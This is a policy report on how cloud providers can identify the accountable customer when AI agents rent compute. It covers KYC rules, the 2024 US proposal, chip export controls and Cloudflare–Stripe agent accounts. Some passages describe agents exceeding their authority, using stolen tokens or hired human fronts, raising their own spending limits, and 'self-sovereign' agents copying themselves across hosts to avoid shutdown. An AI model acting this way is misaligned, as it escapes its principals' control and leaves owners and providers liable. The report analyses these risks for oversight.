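# Identifying the accountable customer when AI agents buy compute on their own

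## Who the customer is when software does the buying

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that uses tools and accounts to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents can now rent computers from cloud providers, which sell processing capacity ("compute") by the hour to anyone with an account and a means of payment. Scripts have started and stopped such machines for years, but normally a person had opened the account first. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require businesses to establish and check who a customer is, developed in banking on the assumption that a person or company was making the transaction. When software does the buying, there still has to be an accountable customer, meaning an identifiable person or company that must answer for the purchase of compute and for its use. Several parties could fill that role, and some agents buy without permission from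 any of them.

### What an agent does when it rents a server

Suppose a small software firm has given its AI agent a standing instruction to keep its software tests running. One night the tests need more computing power than the firm's own machines have, so the agent rents a server with an AI chip for an assumed $2 an hour.

The agent needs a way to pay and an account with the provider, which is the record that the provider bills and can suspend. It also needs an access token, a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider's systems treat the request as coming from the account. The agent then requests a server of a certain type, and billing begins when the server starts. If the agent doesn't shut the server down, the firm owes $48 a day, or $1,440 after thirty days. The token is the weak point in this sequence because it shows only that the sender has the string,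 so the provider's systems treat anyone who has it as the firm.

Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and software, says humans used to handle the account, the means of payment and the token directly. On 30 April 2026 it let agents handle all three, through a protocol it designed with the payment company Stripe. A person must still sign in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and add a payment method if Stripe has none on file. The agent can do the rest. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, enough for 50 hours of the example server. This limit protects the firm from a ruinous bill, but the agent could still buy 50 hours the firm doesn't want.

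Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, distinguish four levels of how closely people supervise an agent. At Level 0, the agent only advises. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction, and people approve the exceptions. At Level 2, it transacts on its own within set policies, and people review the results periodically. At Level 3, people set only high-level goals and constraints. The testing agent is at Level 2, so it is quite possible that nobody at the firm knows about the server until the next review.

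### Five parties who could be the customer

If one firm fills every role, the question of who the customer is hardly arises. Ordinary business arrangements are enough to pull the roles apart. Suppose that the firm holds the cloud account but its parent company's card pays the bill. A freelance engineer gave the instruction about the tests. The agent runs on the systems of another company, which sells coding agents by subscription and built this one on a model from an AI developer. That gives five candidates:

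- the account holder (the firm)
- the payer (the parent company)
- the person giving instructions (the freelancer)
- the company running the agent (the subscription seller)
- the developer of the model (the AI developer)

None of the five parties has done anything unusual, and each has a different but weak claim to be the customer. The firm agreed to the provider's terms but may not have known about this purchase. The parent company supplied the money, though it may never have heard of the tests. The freelancer's intention led to the purchase, but he has never dealt with the provider. The subscription seller probably has the best record of what the agent did and the quickest means of stopping it. The model's developer shaped the agent's general behavior and knows nothing about this server.

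The most readily available legal concept is agency, in which one party, the principal, authorises another to act on its behalf. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to a user who delegates a task to an AI agent, and notes that the developer is "a third person in the room" who defines the scope and scale of what the agent can do. In the example, the principal is the firm, acting through its freelancer.

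Responsibility could be split among several parties. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act on other companies' platforms, suggests that it should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk in question. The company providing the agent would answer for actions outside the agent's scope and for missing logs. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, or for knowingly overriding a required warning. This seems a sensible way to divide a loss, but it doesn't help a compute provider that receives a request for a server, because the answer depends on the kind of failure and the provider needs a name before anything has failed. The account holder is the natural place to start, because the provider has a contract with them. The hard part is identifying the principal when the account holder is someone else.

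### How banks know their customers

Banks have the longest experience with identifying the accountable customer. The international standard is the Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. FATF last revised the Recommendations in June 2026, and countries write them into their own laws. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, summarise the American version and work out what an equivalent for compute might contain.

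The bank first identifies the customer. For a company, the details in Egan and Heim's compute version include proof of incorporation, a registered address, the directors' names and a tax number, so that there is a definite party to bill or sue. Anyone can type in a company's name, so the bank then checks these details, for instance against a government registry.

A shell company could pass both checks, so the bank must also find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim quote covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. The bank then monitors the account, since a customer who was harmless at first may later launder money, and reports suspicious activity to the government. It keeps records throughout so that an investigator can work out what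 happened.

People find ways around these steps. US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their transactions across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect some customers to break up large computing projects in the same way to stay under a reporting threshold. Splitting would presumably be easier for an agent that can open accounts by itself than for a person. Enforcement also matters. By Egan and Heim's account, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, few banks complied, and reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

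Banks also don't repeat every check at every purchase. On 13 February 2026, RegFollower reports, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) released banks from the duty to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners each time the company opens a new account. Banks must still do so when their own risk procedures require it, or when they learn of facts that cast doubt on the information they have on file. JD Supra's *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners* gives a new signatory on an account as a possible example of such a fact. An agent that takes over an account changes who operates it but not who owns it, and it is at least unclear whether this would prompt a new check.

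*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that cloud providers already collect a wide range of information about client organisations and the people in them, much of it for billing. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US providers had no obligation to verify identities before granting access to advanced AI compute, a gap that a later US proposal set out to close. Providers also see less than banks do, which makes it hard to test what a customer says the machines are for. They know how many chips ran and for how long, but some offer "confidential" computing that makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data.

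Better identity checks would still not show whether the customer authorised a particular purchase. Bank KYC identifies the natural person behind a customer, and it can correctly establish that a certain founder owns the testing firm without establishing that the firm authorised tonight's server. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore proposes "Know Your Agent" checks. A business would ask who operates an agent and which legal person ultimately stands behind it, but also what the agent is technically able to do, what it is permitted to do, and who can pause it or revoke its powers. Most of the trouble arises when an agent is able to do something it is not permitted to do.

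### Five situations at the counter

An AI agent that buys compute may be acting within its authority or exceeding it. It may also be using stolen credentials, buying through a human who poses as the customer, or operating with no current principal.

In the ordinary case, the agent acts within its authority. The firm's agent rents one server for a few dollars, runs the tests and shuts the server down. Such an agent is "sanctioned" in the sense of permitted, unrelated to economic sanctions. In the four remaining situations, the agent is unsanctioned.

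An authorised agent that exceeds its authority still uses the same account and token. It might rent forty servers where one would do, keep a server running after the tests for a job nobody gave it, or take orders from the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, documents identity spoofing and agents that complied with unauthorised requests. It concludes that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owner. In these cases the provider has correctly identified the firm as its customer, and the dispute will be over how much the firm must answer for.

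Stolen credentials make the name on file even more misleading. Suppose a programmer at the firm accidentally pastes the access token into public code, and an agent with no connection to the firm finds it and rents a server. The provider's records identify the firm as the customer, though it is the victim. At the moment of purchase, this can look exactly like the previous two situations, because the token is valid and the card works. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes a supplier that likewise cannot verify whether a purchasing agent is legitimate, within its limits or impersonating a real buyer.

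A human front is a person who opens the account, passes the identity check and hands over the access. Some fronts do this knowingly for a fee, while others are deceived and may think they are helping a young company with its paperwork. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a platform called RentaHuman. Opening an account would take less work than most such tasks. The search for a beneficial owner is meant to get behind fronts, but it presupposes a person who owns or controls the customer, and in this case there may be only software.

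The remaining case is an agent with no present principal. Suppose the testing firm closes and the freelancer moves on, but the agent still has funds and keeps renting its server. A court might well hold the person who launched it responsible, but nobody is directing it now. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for the fully developed version, a persistent system that acquires the resources to keep itself running and needs no continuing human participation. They do not think one exists yet.

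An AI system that sustained itself on rented machines without anyone's permission would have to get them in one of the four unsanctioned ways. Qu and colleagues say that for such a system to last, its expected revenue must cover its operating costs, and it must start new copies faster than others take them down. The revenue condition looks demanding at present. One agent they cite reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, while the $2-an-hour server alone would cost $336 a week, though an agent that needs no chip of its own could run for less. The second condition depends on access to hosts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a sceptical survey, argues that a crypto wallet automates an agent's payments without making the agent independent, since administrators can still shut down the servers it runs on. Qu and colleagues accept this for an agent tied to one host or one identity-checked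 account, but expect agents to get around it by copying themselves across hosts. Their access to those hosts depends heavily on whom providers accept as customers. In a 2023 footnote, Egan and Heim wrote that providers should make sure that whoever gains access to compute is a legitimate legal entity. Such a check should stop an agent that applies in nobody's name, but it would do much less against one that uses a stolen token or a hired front, because the legal entity in those cases is legitimate.

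### Identifying before service and tracing after harm

"Finding the customer" can mean identifying customers before serving them or tracing them after harm occurs. Identifying customers first lets a provider refuse them, but it burdens everyone, including honest customers. Tracing starts with the harmful act and works back to a system and then to a person. On tracing, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says investigators need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It judged the technical schemes for doing so, such as verifiable digital identities for agents and auditable logs, too new for anyone to say whether they would work at scale.

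Identifying the customer doesn't guarantee finding the person responsible for misuse, or vice versa. For example, someone might use a rented server to attack a stranger's website. If the buyer used a stolen token, the provider correctly identified its customer, but an investigator who follows the account will find the wrong person. If the buyer paid from a wallet and gave no name, the provider didn't identify its customer, but the payment history or the machine from which the agent connected may still lead to a person.

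*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes how tracing failed at a company that used agents for KYC checks on a consumer credit product. Auditors needed to reconstruct from a single case number which factors had produced an applicant's outcome, whereas the research the team had read treated authorisation as the main question. The team had logs of the agents' actions but could not connect them to the decisions they belonged to. The agents also ran on shared system accounts with far more permissions than any one task required, because the company's identity system was designed for employees with job descriptions. This is one team's report on its own deployment, and lending is not cloud hosting, but a provider that logs only which account rented a server would have a similar problem, because it could not trace the rental beyond the account.

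The accountable customer becomes harder to identify as time passes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant brings in agents built on several companies' models, and together they route the traffic through nearby networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the routing. The paper uses "thin identity" for the tie between an AI's action and a human principal, and likens it to know-your-customer (KYC) checks in finance. A server that costs $2 an hour can be gone by morning, well before anyone complains, leaving only a line on a bill and whatever the provider, the firm and the company running the agent logged that night.

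## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to establish who their customers are and verify the identity of the foreign ones. The proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers most of what a provider might need to know about someone who rents its servers. The Department does not appear to have made it binding, but its definitions still show what happens when a rule written for people and companies is applied to purchases made by an AI agent.

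The Department was concerned about foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. Some go through resellers who may not track their users' identities. On 19 January 2021 President Trump (2021) signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Department to propose identification rules for foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the planned rules to foreign resellers and called for reports on the training of large AI models. The 2024 proposal was meant to carry out both orders.

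### Who would count as a customer

A provider is any US person offering "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, so a customer couldn't avoid identification by using one. It also covers content delivery networks and proxy services, but not domain name registration. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers don't count as providers.

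A reseller holds an account to pass the service on to someone else. American resellers would have the same duties as providers, though they could adopt the original provider's procedures by agreement. An American provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers check their own customers, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had left failures uncorrected. A company that sells coding agents by subscription could be a reseller if it rents servers in bulk and lets its users' agents run anything on them.

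The proposal defines a customer as "any individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" to create or maintain an account. An individual is a natural person, and an entity is a corporation, partnership, trust or other organisation. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot be the customer under this text, even if it does all the buying. Beneficial owners must also be natural persons. To identify them, the proposal uses the test that Egan and Heim quoted in 2023, which requires the provider to trace ownership through a parent company to the people who own it.

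### What the provider would have to find out

Each provider would write its own identification programme, suited to its size and risks. The provider would first determine whether the customer and all the beneficial owners are US persons. That category covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. If they all are US persons, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account, but the provider would have to use reasonable diligence to check any claim to be a US person.

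Suppose the testing firm is a Delaware company whose owners all live in the United States. The provider could stop there. Now suppose that an investor in Lisbon, who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, controls 30 percent of the firm through its parent company. The investor is a foreign beneficial owner, and the account falls under the rule. For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, the provider must obtain the following before it opens the account:

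- the full legal or business name
- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the jurisdiction under whose laws it is organised and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a crypto wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access

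The proposal is not quite consistent about what providers must collect from American customers. Its preamble would have providers collect a similar minimum of information from all prospective customers, but the regulatory text requires the listed information only from foreign ones and lets providers decide what they need to ask the rest.

The provider would then verify these details with documents or by other methods until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because public feedback persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. It asked for comments on whether providers should accept digital identification.

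The provider is supposed to verify identities before opening an account. But the programme must also set terms for using an account while the provider is still verifying identities, perhaps with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Department asked whether it should allow this at all. Such access would be convenient for a person, but an agent that needs a server for one night could finish its work and leave before the check ended.

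Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. In Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's hypothetical, the FBI calls after three months, well within that period. Providers would also certify their programmes to the Department every year and report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified. If an agent kept its server running after the firm had closed, the account would still be in use, so the two years would not begin. The provider would still have the records, but they would name a firm that no longer existed. The programme must include periodic checks that customers' information is still accurate, which might reveal the closure, but the proposal sets no interval for them.

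### Objections from providers and on privacy

The Department had asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Some thought the effort would fail because malicious users are skilled at avoiding identity checks. Others warned that the Department's power to bar accounts from particular countries or people, a separate part of the proposal, would drive foreign business to providers outside the United States.

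The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to concerns about cost by offering flexible procedures and estimating the expense. It estimated that checking each new account would take about twenty minutes of an operations manager's time and cost $39. It assumed that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. The upper figure looks low for a large cloud company, and agents that open accounts on their own would presumably raise the number. Each check would also cost nearly as much as twenty hours on the testing firm's $2-an-hour server. Automating the checks could lower the cost, but they would have to remain reliable when AI agents are the applicants.

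Commenters raised privacy concerns under European and Californian data protection law. The Department answered that these laws either don't protect the information in question or allow its collection under an exemption. The proposal also limits access to the records to people with a need to know. This addresses the legal objection better than the practical one. A provider would still hold names, home addresses, payment details and a log of internet addresses for years, and most of the people on file would have done nothing wrong. Exempting wholly American accounts reduces the amount collected, but the exemption is based on nationality rather than risk.

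The evasion objection is harder to answer. A hacker with forged papers may pass the check, because the provider only has to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is. An American hired as a front wouldn't need forged papers. The rule doesn't cover an account that an American opens in his own name unless he is acting for a foreign owner, and the provider would have to find that out. The best reply is that investigators can at least question the front, though only if the provider recorded who he was.

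### An exemption based on monitoring

Providers could apply to be excused from the identification programme if they ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". They would list red flags, such as suspicious identity papers, unusual activity on an account, or a customer's report that someone had broken into it. They would watch for them and respond, for instance by contacting the customer, changing the passwords or suspending the account. The Department would also consider whether the applicant cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement and whether it shared data with other providers through a consortium.

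Some commenters had opposed any exemption as contrary to the purpose of the 2021 order. For purchases by agents, though, monitoring might work better than the main rule. An identity check would miss an agent with a stolen token, but a provider could phone the firm if it noticed forty servers starting at 3 a.m. on an account that had never used more than one. But the provider needs some idea of what is normal, and one extra server for a night of tests looks normal whether or not anybody authorised it.

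### Reports on large training runs

The proposal includes a separate reporting duty for the training of powerful AI models, and no exemption removes it. A provider would have to tell the Department within 15 days of learning that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected dates, the type of chip and the precautions against theft of the model. Being aware of a high probability that a transaction could have this result would count as knowledge, so a provider couldn't protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

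The duty covers transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, wording that would fit an agent renting machines for its principal. The duty also covers a run that doesn't meet the technical conditions at first but later does, which could matter if an agent kept adding machines to an unmonitored job.

Each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Most of the listed violations are failures by providers. The ban on false statements covers statements made to the Department, so it is doubtful whether it would apply to a customer, or a customer's agent, giving a provider a false name.

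### What became of the rule and the two orders

The proposal still appears to be pending. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal since then. The Department had expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule, so providers would have some time to prepare even if it issued one soon.

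On 20 January 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked Executive Order 14110, the order that called for the training reports. Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, rests on an older national emergency over cyberattacks. The White House continued that emergency beyond 1 April 2026 in a notice that still lists the order among the steps taken under it, so the Department seems to keep its authority to require checks on foreign customers. The duties concerning foreign resellers have lost part of their legal basis, but the 2021 order also mentions verifying foreigners who act as "sub-lessees". A final rule could probably reach some resellers on that basis, though the Department would have to justify those duties again.

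### Customer checks in the chip export rules

While the identification rule made no progress, the government addressed cloud customers through its export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau released an interim final rule that made remote users an explicit subject of export control.

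Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had apparently been able to rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how imports of these chips rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there began to serve customers in China. The new rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company from a listed country. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Macau. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the number of listed countries at 22, not counting Macau. A company counts as being from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

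According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau expects a chip supplier to obtain and keep records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including whether companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

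Unlike the 2024 proposal, these checks are binding, but they are designed to trace a customer's ownership and would not detect a thief using the account.

The legal basis for the November rule is also uncertain. The Bureau earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming it needed new authority from Congress. According to National Law Review, the Bureau now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

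The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let the Bureau regulate and license remote access to controlled items and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Soon afterwards, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach a group of chip proposals to the annual defence bill. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

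### Identification above a compute threshold

Egan and Heim's scheme, which they proposed before the 2024 rule, is narrower in one respect. Providers would apply know-your-customer checks only to customers who use enough compute to develop frontier AI models (the most capable ones), and would report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold would rise over time, because frontier models need more compute as the field advances and a fixed threshold would eventually cover ordinary developers.

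Egan and Heim argued for acting through cloud providers because rented compute is easier to control than chips. Once a company has bought a chip, the government has little control over its use, but a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time. The threshold also addresses some of the complaints about cost and privacy, since few customers would have to provide information, but it means the provider learns little about small customers. They accepted this because they aimed to oversee the development of frontier models. An agent that keeps itself running on rented machines presents a different problem, because running software usually takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

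Executive Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold for training reports at 10^26 computing operations. The 2024 proposal left the final conditions to later interpretive rules. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an advanced AI chip, would have to run continuously for about 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would need 116 days. The testing firm's agent, using one chip for one night, falls far below this threshold.

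The November export rule sets its threshold by computing capacity, not by the total work done. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. At the assumed $2 an hour for each chip, a customer could spend almost $1,500 an hour, or $36,000 a day, and stay below the threshold. The agent that rents forty servers when it needs only one reaches about 5 percent of it.

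An agent might also stay below the threshold by splitting its computing between providers. The November rule adds together capacity in "linked" data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so dividing one training run between two sites shouldn't avoid it. But copies of an agent that each rent a single server from a different provider and do separate work may not count as linked. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also cover students and small firms, and it would have to fall almost to zero to catch an agent with a single server.

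China requires cloud providers to identify their customers regardless of how much compute they buy. Under its Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022, providers of services including cloud and server hosting must require users' real identities and refuse anyone who doesn't supply one. Unlike the American proposal, the law applies whether or not the user is foreign. The provider of the testing firm's server would have to obtain the customer's real identity, whatever the server's size.

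### The testing firm's server under the 2024 text

This example uses the version of the firm with the investor in Lisbon and assumes that the Department had adopted its proposal unchanged. The agent finds that the firm's usual provider has no chips free, so it applies for an account with another American provider.

The form lists the firm as the customer and the investor as a beneficial owner. The parent company pays the bill, but only a natural person can be a beneficial owner, so its card number appears under the means of payment instead. The freelancer who gave the instruction doesn't appear, because directing an agent is not the same as controlling the firm. The model's developer doesn't appear either. The subscription seller isn't named, but its agent connects from the seller's systems, so the logged internet addresses may point to the seller. Those addresses are the only trace of the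 agent in the file, and the regulatory text wouldn't require the provider to log them if the firm were wholly American.

Nothing in the proposal prevents the agent from filling in the form. The provider must obtain the information from the customer, but the text doesn't specify who has to enter it. An agent with access to the firm's files could upload its certificate of incorporation and answer follow-up questions. The provision that comes closest to checking who is submitting the information concerns "signatories", the people authorised to sign for a company. The provider must seek further information about them when it can't otherwise verify the company or comes to doubt its identity. Neither condition is met in this case, because the firm is real and its papers are in order.

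The firm named on the form may therefore not meet the definition of a customer. The customer is whoever contracts with the provider, and the law of agency determines whether the agent had authority to bind the firm to a contract. If the agent had no authority, the provider could hold a complete and accurate file on a firm that never agreed to become its customer.

A second account makes this more likely. A new provider would have to start its checks from scratch, because the proposal creates no common register of accounts. Sharing data through the consortium is voluntary and counts only towards an exemption. Even the original provider would have to identify the customer before opening another account, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to ask the firm's owners whether they wanted one. If the agent gave an email address that only it reads, the firm might first learn of the account from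 its parent company's card statement.

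## Cloudflare and Stripe: accounts that an agent opens for a signed-in person

Cloudflare began letting agents open accounts on 30 April 2026, when the Commerce Department's checks were not in force, and it chose a much lighter arrangement. It relies on Stripe to identify the customer instead of investigating the customer itself. This normally traces the account to a person who has signed in to Stripe. How useful that is depends on what Stripe knows about the person.

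### From the catalogue to the access token

Suppose the freelancer has signed in to Stripe Projects, the command-line tool through which Stripe offers the protocol, and the testing firm's agent needs somewhere to run the tests. The agent first requests a catalogue of the services that Cloudflare and other providers publish in machine-readable form, then picks whatever suits its task. The user needn't have heard of the provider. Stripe now lists more than 60 providers. Cloudflare's entry covers hosting, databases and storage, while companies such as CreateOS and Depot sell compute, so the agent in this example would more likely get its server from one of those companies.

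When the agent orders a service, Stripe vouches for the user's identity to the provider. If Cloudflare has no account under the user's email address, it opens one immediately. If an account exists, Cloudflare asks the user for permission through OAuth, a standard for giving one service access to an account on another. Render, a hosting company that also takes part, says providers handle the first account request without browser interaction.

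Cloudflare matches accounts by email address, and it asks for permission to use an existing account but not to open a new one. If the firm's Cloudflare account is under the firm's email address and the freelancer signed in to Stripe with his own, Cloudflare will find no match. The agent will get a second account under the freelancer's address, and nobody at the firm will be asked for permission.

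Stripe also sends a payment token, which the provider can charge in place of the card. The agent never sees the card number. Cloudflare then returns an access token. Stripe stores an encrypted copy and also writes the token in plain text to a file on the user's machine, where the agent can use it.

### What a person still has to do

*Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*, a report on the launch from the developer news site InfoQ, lists four things that still need a human: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. It quotes a walkthrough that praises the protocol for involving people at the steps with legal and financial consequences.

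That description is fair for the first purchase but less so for later ones. To avoid interruptions, Stripe advises users to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a payment method before the agent starts work. A linked account stays authorised until the user removes the link, so the permission could be months older than the purchase.

An agent can also accept a provider's terms, and Stripe will treat that acceptance as the user's. Cloudflare said in April that humans must accept its terms, but Stripe's tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. A sample command in Stripe's reference uses this option to add a service with no human input. Under Stripe's terms, last updated in March 2026, the user's decision to order a service counts as accepting the provider's terms.

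### What Cloudflare learns and what Stripe checks

When a user orders a service, Stripe may give the provider:

- the user's name
- an email address
- the identifier of the user's Stripe account
- the payment token

A broader clause lets Stripe share a mobile number, a billing address and the last four digits of a card. These would cover much of what the 2024 proposal required for an individual, and Cloudflare can log IP addresses itself. For a company, they don't include the place of incorporation or the beneficial owners, so Cloudflare would learn nothing about the investor in Lisbon.

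Cloudflare relies on Stripe's assurance that the name belongs to the person who signed in. Stripe's terms require users to be adults, to give accurate information and not to be the target of government sanctions, but the only provision for checking any of this is that Stripe "may verify your identity". The Stripe Projects documentation describes a sign-in and, for paid services, a payment method, but no further identity check that every user must pass. A firm that already takes customers' payments through Stripe has presumably given Stripe much more information. For a new user, the card may be the best evidence of identity, since the bank that issued it probably knows who the cardholder is, though the cardholder may not be the user.

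Stripe asks for somewhat more in a newer product for other platforms, which is in private preview and open only to companies it has approved. According to Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, Stripe may require an account owner's legal name, date of birth and a one-time code sent by email. Stripe warns platforms that a contact email doesn't by itself establish who the owner is. It adds that some providers may require "verified KYC information", but its example is a verified email address, which is less than a bank would require. An agent with access to a mailbox could enter the code itself, and Stripe's catalogue of providers includes an email service called AgentMail.

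Stripe's terms define the user as "the individual using Stripe Projects" and make that user the provider's customer. The user must also be acting as a business, developer or professional, so the freelancer could argue that he was acting for the firm. But Cloudflare's file would contain his name, his email address and a token for the card he added, which might be the parent company's. The firm might not appear in it. Under the 2024 proposal, by contrast, the provider's file named the firm and left out the freelancer.

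The terms also make the user responsible for every transaction by the agent, even one that exceeded its authority or resulted from a hallucination, unless a technical error by Stripe caused it. A court might not enforce all of that. If it did, the provider could bill the user without finding out whether they authorised the purchase. But the provider still can't tell whether an agent followed the user's instructions.

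### Other platforms in Stripe's place

Cloudflare calls Stripe the "Orchestrator", the platform that vouches for a signed-in user and passes on payment. Any platform with signed-in users can take this role. In Cloudflare's example, a company that sells a coding agent makes one call to Cloudflare's systems, Cloudflare opens an account for the user, and the company receives an access token to act on the user's behalf. Cloudflare can also be the Orchestrator itself, and it described a similar arrangement in which its customers order databases from PlanetScale and pay with the method they already have on file.

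In the running example, the subscription seller could therefore vouch for the freelancer. Cloudflare would know as much about him as the seller did, which might be a name he typed in and an email address. Cloudflare's announcement sets no minimum for how a platform must identify its users. Cloudflare invited platforms to get in touch and promised a more official specification, so it may well be selective about which ones it accepts. But requiring users to be signed in is much weaker than requiring them to be identified. Banks, by contrast, can't treat a customer as identified merely because he has a login somewhere else.

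Stripe's newer product has more safeguards for platforms that build on it. The platform creates a Stripe account for each workspace or organisation, which is closer to naming the firm as the customer. Stripe tells platforms not to let a coding agent call the system directly. Before each paid purchase, the platform should show an authorised user the service, price, terms and spending limit, and record who approved it and when. If the price or terms change before the purchase, the platform must ask again.

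An investigator could use such a record to find out whether anyone had authorised tonight's server, but the platform holds the record. Stripe's request for a new service contains the provider, the service and its configuration, but no proof of the approval. A provider would have to trust that the platform had asked for approval, because a platform that skipped the step would send the same request. Stripe can also allow a platform to pay with its own payment method, in which case the payer and the account owner are different parties by design.

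### A limit for each provider

If the agent left the $2-an-hour server running from 9 p.m. on Friday, the charges would reach Stripe's default limit of $100 a month at 11 p.m. on Sunday.

The limit applies to each provider separately. Stripe gives the example of a user with three providers and a limit of $100, who can end up paying $300. With 60 providers, the total would be $6,000 a month, or 3,000 hours of the example server, although many of the 60 don't sell compute. To cap the total, the user has to set limits for each provider that add up to the budget. That takes some foresight, because the agent may choose providers the user has never heard of.

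The default monthly limit also seems to vary. Kernel, which provides web browsers for agents, warns in its documentation that the limit is often $50 and that a charge above it will fail. Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so an agent with a $50 limit would have to ask the user to raise it before subscribing.

It is less clear whether the agent could raise the spending limit itself. One command changes the limit, and Stripe says that agents use the same commands as people and that every command has options for running without a person. The documentation mentions no separate approval for raising the limit. Unless Stripe asks for confirmation, the limit would protect the user from an agent's mistakes but not from an agent that deliberately raises it to spend more. Platforms using the newer product must get new approval before raising a limit.

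Reaching the limit also may not stop the server. Stripe tells platforms to treat it as a limit on what a provider may charge, and not to assume that the provider will shut anything down. If the provider leaves the server running, its next charge may fail, but the user would still be its customer and might still owe the money.

### Wrong purchases, repeated charges and fraud

InfoQ collected several objections from developers after the launch. Patrick Hughes, writing on DEV Community, feared that an agent would misread its instructions and buy the wrong domain. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, pointed out that this had apparently happened in Cloudflare's own demonstration video, where the prompt specified superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc. The purchase was trivial, but the identity check does little to prevent such mistakes, since the user was real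 and presumably had a valid payment method.

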